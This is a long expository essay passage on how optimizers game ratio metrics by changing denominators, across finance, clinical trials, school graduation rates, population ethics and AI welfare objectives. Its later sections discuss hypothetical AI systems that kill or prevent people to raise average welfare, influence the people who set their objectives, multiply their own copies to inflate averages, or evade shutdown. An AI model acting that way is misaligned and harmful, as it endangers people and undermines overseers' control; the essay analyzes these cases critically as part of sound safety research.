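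Goetzmann and colleagues' best strategy also sells put options, which insure the buyer against a large fall in the market. A fund that does this collects steady premiums and looks safe until the market crashes. Their paper mentions a Dallas hedge fund that claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry in 1998 and seems to have sold puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in that fund.

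The same four economists later looked for a measure that managers couldn't manipulate. Ingersoll, Spiegel and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio performance manipulation and manipulation-proof performance measures*, show that such a measure exists under certain conditions and that it resembles the average of a power utility function. In outline, you average

(1 + x)^(1 − ρ)

over all periods, where x is the return relative to the safe rate, and then work out what constant return would give the same average. The number ρ expresses how much an investor dislikes risk, and somebody has to choose it in advance. With ρ set at 3, the fund that returned 10, 10 and 40 percent is as good as a constant 17.8 percent. The version that gave away its best year is worth only 10.7 percent, so the trick no longer pays.

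When returns in each period are small, this measure is close to the average return minus ρ/2 times the variance (the square of the standard deviation). So it is roughly another case of N − pD, where D is the variance and the price p is ρ/2, which doesn't depend on the manager's record.

It is also separable, in the sense used for the total view. Each period adds its own term to the sum, so past returns don't affect which strategy is best from now on. Past returns do affect the best strategy for maximizing the Sharpe ratio. Goetzmann and colleagues show that a manager whose average return has been negative so far can raise the ratio for the whole period by borrowing very heavily, while a manager with a good record should aim for roughly the same average return as before.

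A score computed from past returns still can't include a crash that hasn't happened yet, so a fund that sells crash insurance will look good on any such measure until a crash comes. A sound measure also doesn't guarantee a sound pay scheme. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game any scheme that rewards superior performance, and that they can capture a substantial share of the fees even when investors delay payment, claw back bonuses or penalize poor results.

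Work in reinforcement learning has made the Sharpe ratio easier to maximise. The standard method, dynamic programming, breaks a long problem into steps and adds up their rewards, which doesn't work for a ratio. Ma and colleagues use Dinkelbach's approach to replace the squared Sharpe ratio with the squared average reward minus a price times the variance. They find the policy that maximises this, set the price to that policy's squared Sharpe ratio, and repeat. They prove that the ratio rises each time until it reaches the highest possible value. They also assign a large artificial variance to any policy with zero variance, because its ratio would otherwise have a zero denominator.

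This solves the intended mathematical problem. But the price comes from the policy's own results, so if the reward model allowed a policy to sell off its best outcomes, the algorithm would favor that policy.

### Who sets the price, and how wrong it can be

The right price depends on the optimizer's situation. In the earlier game, the slow policy earned a sure $1 in 100 moves and the fast policy earned $0.20 on average in 10. At a price of p per move, they score 1 − 100p and 0.2 − 10p, so the slow policy is better if a move costs less than about $0.009. A move costs almost nothing to someone with time for only one game, but $0.02 to someone who can start a new game immediately.

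Head office can judge better than a division manager what capital would earn elsewhere, and it has less to gain from a wrong estimate. A manager who sets the price of capital can easily improve the score by lowering it. Biddle and colleagues list a lower cost of capital as one way to raise residual income, though they consider it harder than the others.

Small mistakes often do no damage. In the three-option example, if a unit really costs 1, any price from about 0.86 to 1.6 leads to the right choice. For larger mistakes there is a limit on the loss. Suppose the true cost is p but the optimizer faces a price of q. Let Dₐ be the denominator of the option it picks and D_b the denominator of the best option. Since the optimizer prefers its own choice at price q, its choice can be worse than the best option, at the true cost, by no more than

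(q − p) × (D_b − Dₐ)

With a true cost of 1, the small, medium and large options are worth 6, 9 and 8. At a price of 2, the optimizer chooses the small option and loses 3 relative to the medium one, within the limit of 5. At a price of 0.5, it chooses the large option and loses 1, within the limit of 3.5.

The limit offers little protection when the denominator can grow indefinitely. Suppose a division can invest as much as it likes at a 9 percent return, and head office charges it 8 percent for capital that costs the company 10 percent. Every extra 100 invested adds 1 to the division's reported residual income but loses the company 1. A manager who earns 30 percent on existing capital and is judged on that ratio would reject these investments. The ratio therefore does less harm here than a price that is slightly too low, so when the denominator is easy to expand and the cost of capital is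 uncertain, it is probably safer to set the price too high than too low.

Firms may have set the price of capital too high. Among large American companies, median residual income was negative in every year from 1988 to 1997. Biddle and colleagues think this could reflect strong competition, but they also mention that Stern Stewart may have overestimated the cost of capital. When the price is too high, managers reject some good projects, as they do when judged on return on investment, but the error doesn't get worse as the division does better.

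The manager would again reject worthwhile projects if head office updated the price from past results. Suppose the division returned 30 percent this year, so head office charges 30 percent for capital next year. The project that earns 20 on 100 now scores −10, and the manager turns it down. Raising the bonus target while keeping the price at 10 percent doesn't have this effect. Balachandran notes that firms typically pay bonuses for improvements in residual income, so a good year makes the next bonus harder to earn. Taking the project still raises this year's residual income by 10, and last year's figure is the same either way. Rising targets can cause a different problem, because a manager who thinks ahead may hold some improvements back for later years.

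### The match with critical levels

If we replace profit with welfare and capital with people, residual income becomes the critical-level score, and c is the charge for each life. For a given set of options, average utilitarians choose as critical-level utilitarians would if they set c at the best average available. On the island whose N inhabitants each have a welfare of 12 − N, the highest attainable average is 11, which occurs with a single inhabitant. If c is 11, no population has a higher critical-level score than that single inhabitant.

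Moving the zero point of welfare is equivalent to changing the price per person. In the earlier example, raising the zero point by 3 lowered each of the five users' welfare levels by 3, so the total fell by the same amount as if the objective had charged 3 per person.

The capital charge and the critical level c have the same form but need different justifications. A company can base its charge on what its capital would earn elsewhere. But the total view already counts any welfare that others lose when a person is added, so c has no further loss to measure, and we can't derive its size from a market or budget. Supporters of a positive critical level have to defend it as a moral judgment about when a life is good enough to add, and they also have to accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

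### When the optimizer misreports the denominator

A fixed price doesn't stop anyone from hiding units. Suppose the division with a profit of 50 and capital of 200 reports only 150 of that capital. Its return on investment rises from 25 to 33 percent and its residual income from 30 to 35. Hiding another 50 raises the return to 50 percent and residual income to 40. Each hidden unit adds p to residual income, but raises the return on investment by more than the one before. Cheating is therefore somewhat less tempting under a fixed price, but a higher price makes hiding more profitable, so setting the price too high also has a drawback.

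Much of the scope for changing the result is legal and comes from deciding what counts as capital. Some firms leave out money they owe to suppliers, arguing that it requires no return, which gives managers a reason to pay bills late. Stern Stewart developed more than 160 possible adjustments to profit and capital, although most clients use only a few. Some adjustments reduce managers' discretion. Others treat spending on research or marketing as capital, so cutting that spending doesn't raise this year's score by the full amount of the cut.

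Managers can also move a cost out of the denominator and into the numerator. Biddle and colleagues describe a manufacturer that adopted economic value added and then began buying parts from wholesalers to hold less stock, allegedly paying up to 15 percent more for them. If capital costs 12 percent a year, holding $100 of parts costs $12 a year in capital, so paying an extra $15 makes sense only for parts that would otherwise sit in the warehouse for at least 15 months. Savings on storage and waste might justify the premium for parts held for less time. But if the capital charge was too high, the firm was paying more for parts to reduce a charge that overstated its real costs.

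The same can happen with people. If the five-user service must pay 3 per account, it can save 3 by merging two users into one household account, without changing anything for either of them. Head office can prevent this only by deciding who counts as a user before the service has a reason to redefine the term.

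## Fixing in advance who is counted

Suppose head office lists the five users before the service acts, and always divides their total benefit by 5. Merging accounts then doesn't raise the score, and losing a user who benefits lowers it. With a fixed cohort, the average and the total also rank outcomes the same way, so nobody has to estimate how much to deduct from the total for each user. Some engineers do the same with language models when they divide a training loss by a constant instead of by the length of the answer.

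A fixed list still needs a value for each person who leaves. Zero is right for a user who no longer gets anything from the service, but it can be badly wrong for a patient who stops taking a drug or a pupil who changes schools. Medical researchers try to keep measuring people who leave, while American high schools may remove some departing students from their lists.

### Intention-to-treat in clinical trials

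In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, so the groups should be alike on average in every other way. Some patients then stop taking their treatment. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out reporting standards that many medical journals endorse, defines an intention-to-treat analysis as one that includes all randomised participants and keeps them in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

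Suppose a trial tests a drug that has no effect on survival, with 100 patients in each group. In each group, 20 patients are frail and 10 of them die, while 8 of the other 80 die. The drug has unpleasant side effects, so the frail patients assigned to it stop taking it.

| Analysis | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counted as assigned | 18 of 100 (18%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
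| People who quit left out | 8 of 80 (10%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| People who quit moved to the placebo group | 8 of 80 (10%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |

Leaving out the people who quit, known as a per-protocol analysis, makes a useless drug look as if it prevents almost half of all deaths. Moving them to the other group, known as an as-treated analysis, makes the drug look even better. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis* recommends that reviewers count excluded patients in the denominator of their original group and any deaths or other events among them in its numerator. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for planning trials, uses the term "healthy adherers bias" for the distortion that can arise when people who follow the treatment differ from those who don't.

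Counting everyone measures the effect of being assigned a drug, which may be smaller than the effect of taking it. The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial from the 1960s, tested clofibrate and other drugs on men who had survived a heart attack. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, 20.0 percent of the clofibrate group died within five years, compared with 20.9 percent of the placebo group. But about a third of the men in each group took less than 80 percent of their pills, so researchers wondered whether clofibrate had a benefit that the comparison didn't show.

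Researchers can estimate the drug's effect on patients who take it properly without dropping anyone. If a share q of patients take the drug properly and it affects only them, the difference between the full groups is q times the drug's effect on those patients, so dividing the observed difference by q gives that effect. Here q is 0.665 and the difference is 0.9 points, so the estimate is about 1.4 points. This is still small, and it assumes that the men who took fewer pills got no benefit.

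Missing results are harder to deal with. If 10 of 100 patients disappear and 18 of the other 90 die, the true death rate could be anywhere from 18 to 28 percent. Hopewell and colleagues warn that filling the gaps with estimates avoids bias only under strong assumptions, which researchers may be unable to check. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* mentions other patients whom researchers exclude after randomisation, including those who never received their treatment or turned out to be ineligible. Some researchers call an analysis of the remaining patients "modified intention-to-treat". Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to avoid that label and state exactly whom they counted.

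### The cohort graduation rate

American states used to define high school graduation rates in their own ways. Some didn't follow a group of pupils from entry to graduation, and many didn't fully account for dropouts, which made their rates too high. The U.S. Department of Education's *Title I—Improving the Academic Achievement of the Disadvantaged* (2008) replaced these measures with a single federal rule. The rate is now

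graduates within four years / (first-time ninth graders + transfers in − transfers out, emigrants and deaths)

The numerator counts only pupils who earn a regular diploma. Without the words "first-time", a pupil who repeats ninth grade could join the next year's group and count as graduating in four years after spending five in high school.

The Department had first proposed that states temporarily use the averaged freshman graduation rate, an estimate that doesn't follow individual pupils. It dropped this after commenters objected that the estimate would be too high where many pupils leave before tenth grade, and couldn't adjust for families moving in or out. It also dropped a proposal to let states move pupils who needed more time into a later cohort. Under the final rule, these pupils stay in their original cohort, and states may publish a separate rate that counts later graduations.

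Suppose 100 pupils start at a school, of whom 60 graduate, 20 drop out and 20 transfer. Counting everyone, the graduation rate is 60 percent. Excluding the transfers raises it to 60/80, or 75 percent. If the school then relabels 15 of the dropouts as transfers, the rate rises to 60/65, or 92 percent, although no more pupils have graduated. The first false label adds about 0.9 points and the fifteenth about 1.4, so the incentive to relabel another dropout grows with each false label.

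Excluding genuine transfers is reasonable. If 15 of the 20 graduate elsewhere, 75 of the original 100 have graduated, and using the 60 percent figure would penalize the school for pupils it no longer teaches. A pupil who moves to another public school in the same state joins the matching cohort there, so the state still counts that pupil. But if the school records a pupil as having left the country, no other American school counts that pupil.

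How easily a school can shrink the denominator therefore depends on what evidence it needs to remove a pupil. The U.S. Department of Education requires official written proof that a transferring pupil has enrolled somewhere that awards a regular diploma, but for a pupil who emigrates it accepts a note of a phone call with a parent. A pupil who goes to prison without transferring to a diploma-granting programme, or whom the school can't trace, stays in the denominator. One commenter wanted compulsory audits of any school that removed at least 20 percent of its entering class as transfers, but the Department left that decision to the states. In 2015 Congress put a similar definition into law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Every Student Succeeds Act* describes it as the first definition of the graduation rate in federal education law.

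### How well the exclusion rule has held

The federal audit *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates in California* (U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, 2018) found that the state had removed 42,352 pupils from the cohort for the class of 2014. About a quarter of them, 10,543, had gone to adult education or community college, which the rule doesn't accept as a reason for removal. The state had also wrongly counted 1,849 pupils with other qualifications as graduates. Correcting both errors would have lowered the reported rate of 81 percent by about 2 points. Most of that drop comes from returning the 10,543 pupils to the denominator, which would by itself lower the rate to about 79.3 percent.

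The auditors also examined 110 removals in three local school systems and found that 64 lacked the required documents. We can't infer from that sample how often documents were missing statewide, and California replied that a missing document doesn't make the recorded reason false. Officials in two of the three systems said they hadn't known about the requirement. So the audit is good evidence that the exclusion rule was poorly enforced, but weak evidence that anyone was trying to inflate the rate.

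Texas Public Radio (2015) compared the 360,373 ninth graders in Texas in the fall of 2009 with the 289,298 diplomas awarded over the next four years. That gives a graduation rate of about 80 percent, but the state reported 88. Getting 88 percent from the same number of diplomas requires a denominator about 31,600 smaller. Some of those pupils may have moved away, and some of the original ninth graders were probably repeating the year, so we can't infer from the gap how many dropouts the state missed. The education researcher Julian Vasquez Heilig complained that many of the codes for pupils who leave required little documentation.

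Texas will start counting pupils as dropouts when their school gives no reason for their leaving, beginning with those who leave in 2026–27. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Guidance Regarding Underreported Leaver Processing* (2026), the state will assign these missing records code 98, "reason unknown", which counts as dropping out. The change will affect school ratings from 2028. Code 98 already accounted for 37,885 of 38,965 dropout records in an agency table for 2023–24. The new default seems sensible because it gives schools a reason to look for pupils they lose track of. It won't catch a school that files a false reason, so the documents still matter.

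### Counting only people who exist anyway

Averaging lifetime welfare stops an early death from shrinking the denominator, but the optimizer can still change the average by changing who is born. Person-affecting views can prevent this. They start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and the strict versions ignore "extra" people, whose existence depends on the choice. One version counts only people alive now, while another also counts future people who will exist whichever option we choose.

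The case for these views rests on whether anyone could complain. A couple who decide not to have a child deprive nobody of a life, whereas parents who neglect their child fail that child. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this position as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

A fixed group also avoids some of the worst results of the other views. It gives no reason to prefer a tiny population of slightly happier people. Moving from a million people at 100 to a hundred million at 3 also counts as worse, since the original million lose 97 points each and nobody else counts. The average view implies that a person's life has less value the happier their brother is, which Grill finds implausible. With a constant divisor, each person's welfare contributes the same amount however happy their brother is.

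The obvious objection is that newcomers matter too. If we count only people alive now, we can give ourselves a small benefit today and leave our great-grandchildren in misery without lowering the score. Even the version that includes some future people doesn't penalize creating a child who will suffer terribly, because it doesn't count a child who needn't have existed.

Many defenders reply that a bad life counts against creating someone, but a good life doesn't count in favour of it. Larry Temkin's version ignores people whose existence depends on the choice, except that we should avoid harming them. But any large new generation will include some people with terrible lives. If nothing can offset those lives, it looks better for humanity to die out. Teruji Thomas describes a softer version in which good new lives can cancel out bad ones but can't push the newcomers' total above zero. New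 lives worth −10 and +18 contribute 0, so the good lives remove the objection to having the new generation without giving us a reason to have it.

### The non-identity problem

Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose lifetime welfare will be 40, or wait a few months and have a child whose lifetime welfare will be 70. Waiting costs her 1 point of welfare. The later child would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. A strict person-affecting view counts only people who will exist whatever she chooses. That excludes both children, so the view counts only the woman's 1-point loss from waiting and recommends conceiving now. The child conceived now can't complain either, because the alternative was never to live. Yet most people think it would be better to wait. Derek Parfit made this non-identity problem famous in the 1980s.

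The same thing happens on a much larger scale with a major energy policy, which changes where people live and work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a couple of centuries, perhaps nobody alive under one policy would have existed under an alternative. The group of people who will exist under either policy then includes hardly anyone from the distant future, so the view leaves out most of the people the policy affects.

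Some philosophers accept this and say that our intuition about waiting is mistaken. Others fix places instead of people, so "her child" is one place in the count, and waiting raises its welfare from 40 to 70. This works well when every option produces the same number of people. If she could have either one child or two, we must decide how to score an empty place, which again requires deciding how much an extra life is worth.

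A moderate view gives extra people some weight, but less than it gives others. If that weight is w, waiting is better when 30w exceeds 1, so even a weight of 1/20 is enough. But a positive weight brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. With a weight of one half, each newcomer at 3 adds 1.5 points, so about 65 million of them outweigh the loss to a million people who fall from 100 to 3. Reducing the weight only raises the number of newcomers required.

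### When the options decide who counts

Another problem with counting only the people who will exist whatever we choose is that this group depends on which options are available. Suppose there are two people, Cora and Dan, and three options.

| Option | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 11 | 1 |
| C | 8 | Never exists |

If only A and B are available, Dan will exist either way, so Cora and Dan both count, and A is better by 15 to 12. If C is also available, Dan's existence depends on the choice, so only Cora counts and B is best. Adding C reverses the ranking of A and B, even though nobody wants C. An optimizer that prefers B can therefore get it by adding a bad option to the list, which removes Dan from the denominator.

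Counting only people alive now avoids this, but the ranking then changes when Dan is born. B is better before his birth and A is better afterwards, so people who choose B in advance will later wish they could switch.

A more promising reply is to choose the option with the smallest total complaint, meaning the sum of how far each person who exists in it falls short of their own best available outcome. The totals are 1 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so A is best whether or not C is available. But this method's ranking of two options can also depend on what else is available. Suppose a parent has a welfare of 10 whether they have no child or a child with a welfare of 5. Nobody falls short in either outcome, so the two tie. Now add an option in which the parent has 3 and the same child has 12. The child at 5 now falls short by 7, and so does the parent in the new option, which makes having no child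 the best choice.

Staying neutral about new lives makes this kind of result hard to avoid. If having the child at welfare level 5 is as good as having no child, and so is having the same child at level 10, then the two lives should be equally good. But the life at level 10 is plainly better for the child. A defender of neutrality has to let the ranking depend on which options are available, give up transitivity, or say that a new life makes the outcome incomparable instead of equally good, as critical-range views do. Letting the ranking depend on the options is not absurd, since what we owe someone may well depend on what else we could have done for them, but it is much riskier when the person choosing also decides what the options are.

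### Who gets onto the list

Keeping to a fixed list doesn't correct for how people were chosen for it. The Coronary Drug Project gave all candidates placebo pills for two months before randomisation. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* explains that only men who took at least 80 percent of them could enter the trial. The comparison between groups was still fair, because this selection came before the treatments were randomly assigned. But the death rates describe men who had shown they could follow instructions, and they may not apply to other patients. When the score is a single average with no comparison group, selection at entry can distort it directly. A school that turns away weak applicants can raise its graduation rate without teaching anyone better, just as it can raise its average test score by keeping weak pupils out of the exam.

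The list's date matters for the same reason. If the five-user service knows that head office will draw up the list on 1 January, it can drop the user worth 2 in December and start the year with an average of 7 instead of 6. Head office can prevent this by using a list from before it announced the target. But an old list leaves out the sixth user, worth 5, and the service has no reason to admit that user if doing so makes the first five even slightly worse off. Updating the list every year would count newcomers, but it would also let the service choose each December who is on it.

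## Welfare objectives for AI and the case against a single aggregate

Head office can draw up the list so that the service doesn't control it. That would be much harder with an AI system that ran a large part of an economy, because its decisions would affect how many people are born, how long they live and perhaps how many AI minds exist. Most writing about such systems consists of thought experiments and formal models. The few experiments on real systems are much narrower.

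### Average or total welfare as the goal

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an economy in which AI has automated all work and makes the important decisions. They ask what the AI would do if its goal were some aggregate of human welfare. If it maximized total welfare, it would aim for a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximized average welfare, it would aim for a small population, which they think could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

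Automation makes the average view more extreme here. A person who works adds something to output, but when machines produce everything, a new person only takes a share. Suppose the economy produces 1,000 units, shared equally, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their share, so a life on one unit has a welfare of zero. Average welfare is highest with a single person, who gets everything and has a welfare of 6.9. Total welfare is highest with about 368 people, who each have a welfare of 1. Growiec and Prettner also allow compromises that multiply utility by N^ν, where N is the population and ν lies between 0 (the average) and 1 (the total). In this example, setting ν to one half gives about 135 people with a welfare of 2 each. (Their printed formula applies the utility function to everyone's combined consumption, but their verdict on the average only follows if it applies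 to consumption per person.)

Killing people removes them from the count only if the AI averages over the people alive at each moment. Growiec and Prettner cite Grill for their version, but Grill averages by birth year, which keeps the dead in the denominator. The remark about killing is also an inference from the formula, since the paper's calculations take population growth as given and don't show an AI reducing the population.

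*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) discusses a cruder thought experiment by Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI told to make all people happy kills everybody, since nobody is then unhappy. If the goal were the share of people who are happy, killing everybody would give 0/0, so the AI would have to leave someone alive. In Aliman and Kester's variation, a secret genocide continues until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish. They suggest that the objective should include how the people who set it feel about each scenario, and argue that Arrhenius's kind of impossibility theorem doesn't apply to rankings that depend on those people in this way. But such an objective gives the AI a reason to influence them.

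Studies of existing language models mostly examine their answers to moral dilemmas. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models didn't consistently judge by outcomes or by duties. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. Asking "Should I...?" could trigger safety refusals, but when asked whether diverting the trolley is morally permissible, all four converged on utilitarian answers. Everyone in the dilemma already exists, so we can't infer from these answers whether a model would favour average or total welfare when it could change the number of people.

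### Eckersley's argument against complete rankings

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that the problem goes beyond choosing between the average and the total. An objective function, in the strict sense, gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes. Impossibility theorems like Arrhenius's show that every such ranking of populations violates at least one strong moral intuition. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as autonomous weapons and medical decision software, shouldn't have strict objective functions.

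Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the result still assigns each outcome a single number, as a reward model does. Mixing the average with the total doesn't avoid it either. Suppose we score populations by their average welfare plus 0.2 times their total. Ten people at welfare 10 and twenty people at welfare 6 then both score 30. With a thousand times as many people in each group, the scores are 20,010 and 24,006, and the average hardly matters. We could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer does, but Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build one into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

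Eckersley's alternative is a partial ordering, in which one outcome can be better than another, worse, equal or incomparable. For example, we could call one population better than another only if it is at least as good on both the average and the total, and better on at least one. Cutting a user's benefit from 10 to 8 would then be worse, because it lowers both. But no two rows in the original five-user table can be ranked, because the one with the higher average always has the lower total. A system using this ordering would have no reason to drop or add users.

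Many people think that, of Huemer's three populations, A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z, which makes a cycle. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons must be left open in any such cycle. Leaving only A and Z incomparable doesn't work, because if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, transitivity makes Z better than A. The critical range from 0 to 5 leaves two comparisons open, since it ranks Z above A+ but leaves both incomparable with A.

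Critical ranges don't fully escape the impossibility results, because they leave options incomparable and so still violate two of the conditions in Arrhenius's 2011 theorem. Eckersley treats incomparability as a milder failure than ranking two options wrongly. That seems reasonable for a system that can stop and ask someone, but less so for one that has to act.

### Choosing between incomparable options

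Eckersley suggests that a system facing incomparable options could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, treat the options as equal, look for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing still has consequences, since some number of people will be born whether or not a planning system acts. Asking a person takes time, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its driver.

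Choosing at random can make someone worse off and no one better off. Suppose the five-user service drops the user worth 2, then lets them back on a plan worth only 1. The first step raises the average from 6 to 7 and lowers the total from 30 to 28. The second lowers the average to 5.8 and raises the total to 29. Neither step counts as worse, because the two measures move in opposite directions, but together the steps lower both. We can prevent this by forbidding the system from choosing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but then it has to remember its past options, and its choice between the same two outcomes can depend on how it got there.

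Wang proposes that a system could recognise incomparable options by using several reward models with slightly different weights and preferring one option to another only when every model ranks it higher. Suppose three models subtract 3, 5 and 7 for each user. Adding a user worth 8 changes their totals by 5, 3 and 1, so the system would add that user. For a user worth 5, the changes are 2, 0 and −2, so the system has no preference. Raising the user's worth to 5.1 would break a tie, but the models still rank the options differently, so the options are incomparable rather than equal. Wang's proposal is conceptual and untested.

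Wang describes a tool that compares policies for allocating donated livers. Researchers used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of these policies. They recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance separately, which let them identify policies that were worse than another on some measure and better on none. They left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The tool puts a partial ordering to practical use, but it only advises on policy and doesn't have to act when the options are incomparable.

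### When uncertainty becomes a single objective

A system could also assign probabilities to complete rankings, and so be, for example, 70 percent confident that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one comparison in a cycle of n comparisons, so the comparisons' probabilities of being wrong add up to at least 1. At least one comparison therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being wrong, which is one third in Huemer's example.

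The obvious way to act on these probabilities, multiplying each theory's score by its probability and adding the results, produces a single weighted objective again. Suppose a million people have an average welfare of 6, and a system that gives the average view 99 percent probability and the total view 1 percent can add one person at 5. The average falls by about a millionth, while the total rises by 5. After weighting, the total view's gain is 0.05, tens of thousands of times larger than the average view's loss, so the system would act almost exactly like one that maximised the total.

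Rescaling the moral theories' scores requires an exchange rate between the theories. A simple majority vote doesn't, but if the average view has 70 percent of the votes, it decides every question. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment, which gives several moral theories a say. Eckersley had already argued in 2018 that such parliaments have their own version of the exchange-rate problem and are still subject to the theorems.

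Uncertainty therefore makes a system more cautious only if its decision rule requires it to hold back, for instance by asking a person whenever it is less than 95 percent confident. Eckersley also offers two conjectures, without proof, that link uncertain objectives to avoiding severe unintended consequences.

### Replacing people with AI minds

The total view can also favour creating AI minds in place of people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider digital minds that could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. They compare these minds to Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings who gain so much from what others give up that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them.

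Critics have turned this into an argument against using total welfare to guide AI. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that if digital minds are cheaper to run, faster to multiply and easier to keep happy than humans, utilitarianism tells us to replace ourselves. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) adds that influential people at AI companies lean towards this view and might accept some risk of human extinction for it. According to the essay, Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest. The essay objects that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs.

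The argument is hypothetical, since nobody has established that any AI has welfare. It also depends less on the total view than its critics suggest. Suppose the resources for one human life could support either a hundred mildly happy digital minds or two very happy ones, and that whichever group exists is the whole population.

| Use of the resources | Total | Average | Critical-level score, c = 20 |
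|---|---|---|---|
| One human at 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 100 digital minds at 10 | 1,000 | 10 | −1,000 |
| Two digital minds at 80 | 160 | 80 | 120 |

Only the total favours the hundred minds, but all three measures favour the two very happy ones, so switching to the average would not protect humans from happier competitors. Counting only the people who already exist would rule out taking resources from them for either group of minds, but it would also ignore future humans. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, records the view that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it. If correct, this would weaken the case based on very happy minds, but not the case based on large numbers.

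*Eigenism* proposes weighting each individual's concern for others by how closely they are connected, and AI Frontiers suggests moving AI in this direction. But an AI could form closer connections with people to make its own welfare count for more. An AI that applied the rule itself might also be more closely connected to its own copies than to any human. *Eigenism* would limit AIs' autonomy until they are part of human society, so some of the protection comes from restricting what they may do.

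### Who enters the count

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a number λ between 0 and 1 to represent how much society counts AI welfare. Society treats AI as a tool and its consumption as waste when λ is 0, and treats AI as humanity's successor and its consumption as welfare when λ is 1. If we add λ times AI welfare to human welfare, a policy that lowers human welfare by 10 and raises AI welfare by 40 is an improvement when λ is above one quarter. We can't determine the right value of λ from economic data.

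Even if we agree that some AIs matter morally, we still have to decide how many there are. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the estimates span several orders of magnitude. They cover systems with outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not those systems feel anything. If one model running on one group of computers acted as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller would count a hundred minds, while someone counting running models would count one.

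If each copy of a digital mind counts as a separate individual, an optimizer can raise average welfare by adding happy copies to the denominator. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 50 and one digital mind has 80, for an average of 52.7. Running 90 copies of that mind instead of one raises the average to 77, although no human is better off. If all 90 count as one individual, the average stays at 52.7.

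Replacing welfare with another quantity doesn't remove the problem. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want AI to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. Someone who can reliably choose between k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two is worth one bit. The group's score at a given moment is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

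where I₁ is the first person's power in bits, and so on, and ξ sets how strongly the score favours those with little power. With ξ at 1, two people with one bit each score 0. A third person with one bit lowers the score to −0.58, and leaving one of the original two out of the sum raises it to 1. Every newcomer with limited power therefore lowers P, even if nobody else is affected. If someone who loses all power stays in the sum with zero bits, the score falls to −0.58 instead of rising.

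Heitzig and Potham avoid this incentive by fixing the group, and acknowledge that questions about population ethics and who counts as human are likely to arise in very large settings. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), tests a working program in a small grid world. In all five training runs, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a simulated human. The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but because it included only one human, it can't show what happens when the group changes.

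### Constraints instead of a better aggregate

Designers could instead forbid an AI to kill people or create minds without permission, whatever its objective. If this keeps the population fixed, the average and the total rank options the same way, and the AI doesn't need a theory of population ethics. Designers could build in such a rule with a lexical ordering, which compares options on the first requirement and uses the second only to break ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses this kind of ordering to make evading a shutdown command impermissible, however useful it would be for the system's task.

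Heitzig and Potham's formula gives a large weight to a person's last choice between two goals, but it doesn't rule out taking that choice away. With ξ at 1, no gain to one other person with one bit can make up for the loss, but raising two such people from one bit to three can. A lexical rule against taking away anyone's last choice would forbid this trade however many people benefited.

Absolute priority has its own problem because almost every action carries some risk of death. A hospital system that had to minimise this risk first would spend its whole budget on tiny reductions and have nothing left for treating pain. Designers can allow risks below a threshold, but they must then choose the threshold and stop the system from splitting a dangerous plan into steps that each fall below it. A rule can also be impossible to follow, and Heitzig and Potham warn of this for a rule that an AI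 must never let long-term human power fall.

Constraints work best when changing the count takes a distinct action that people can check, such as closing an account or starting another copy of a model. If an AI system can change the count only through such actions, constraints are probably a better safeguard than any formula for aggregating welfare. They help much less with housing or tax policy, which can change how many children people have without anyone killing or deliberately creating a person. An AI advising on such policies can leave the choice to a government, but the government then has to decide how much the extra lives are worth.

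## How banks, companies, schools and hospitals respond to ratio targets

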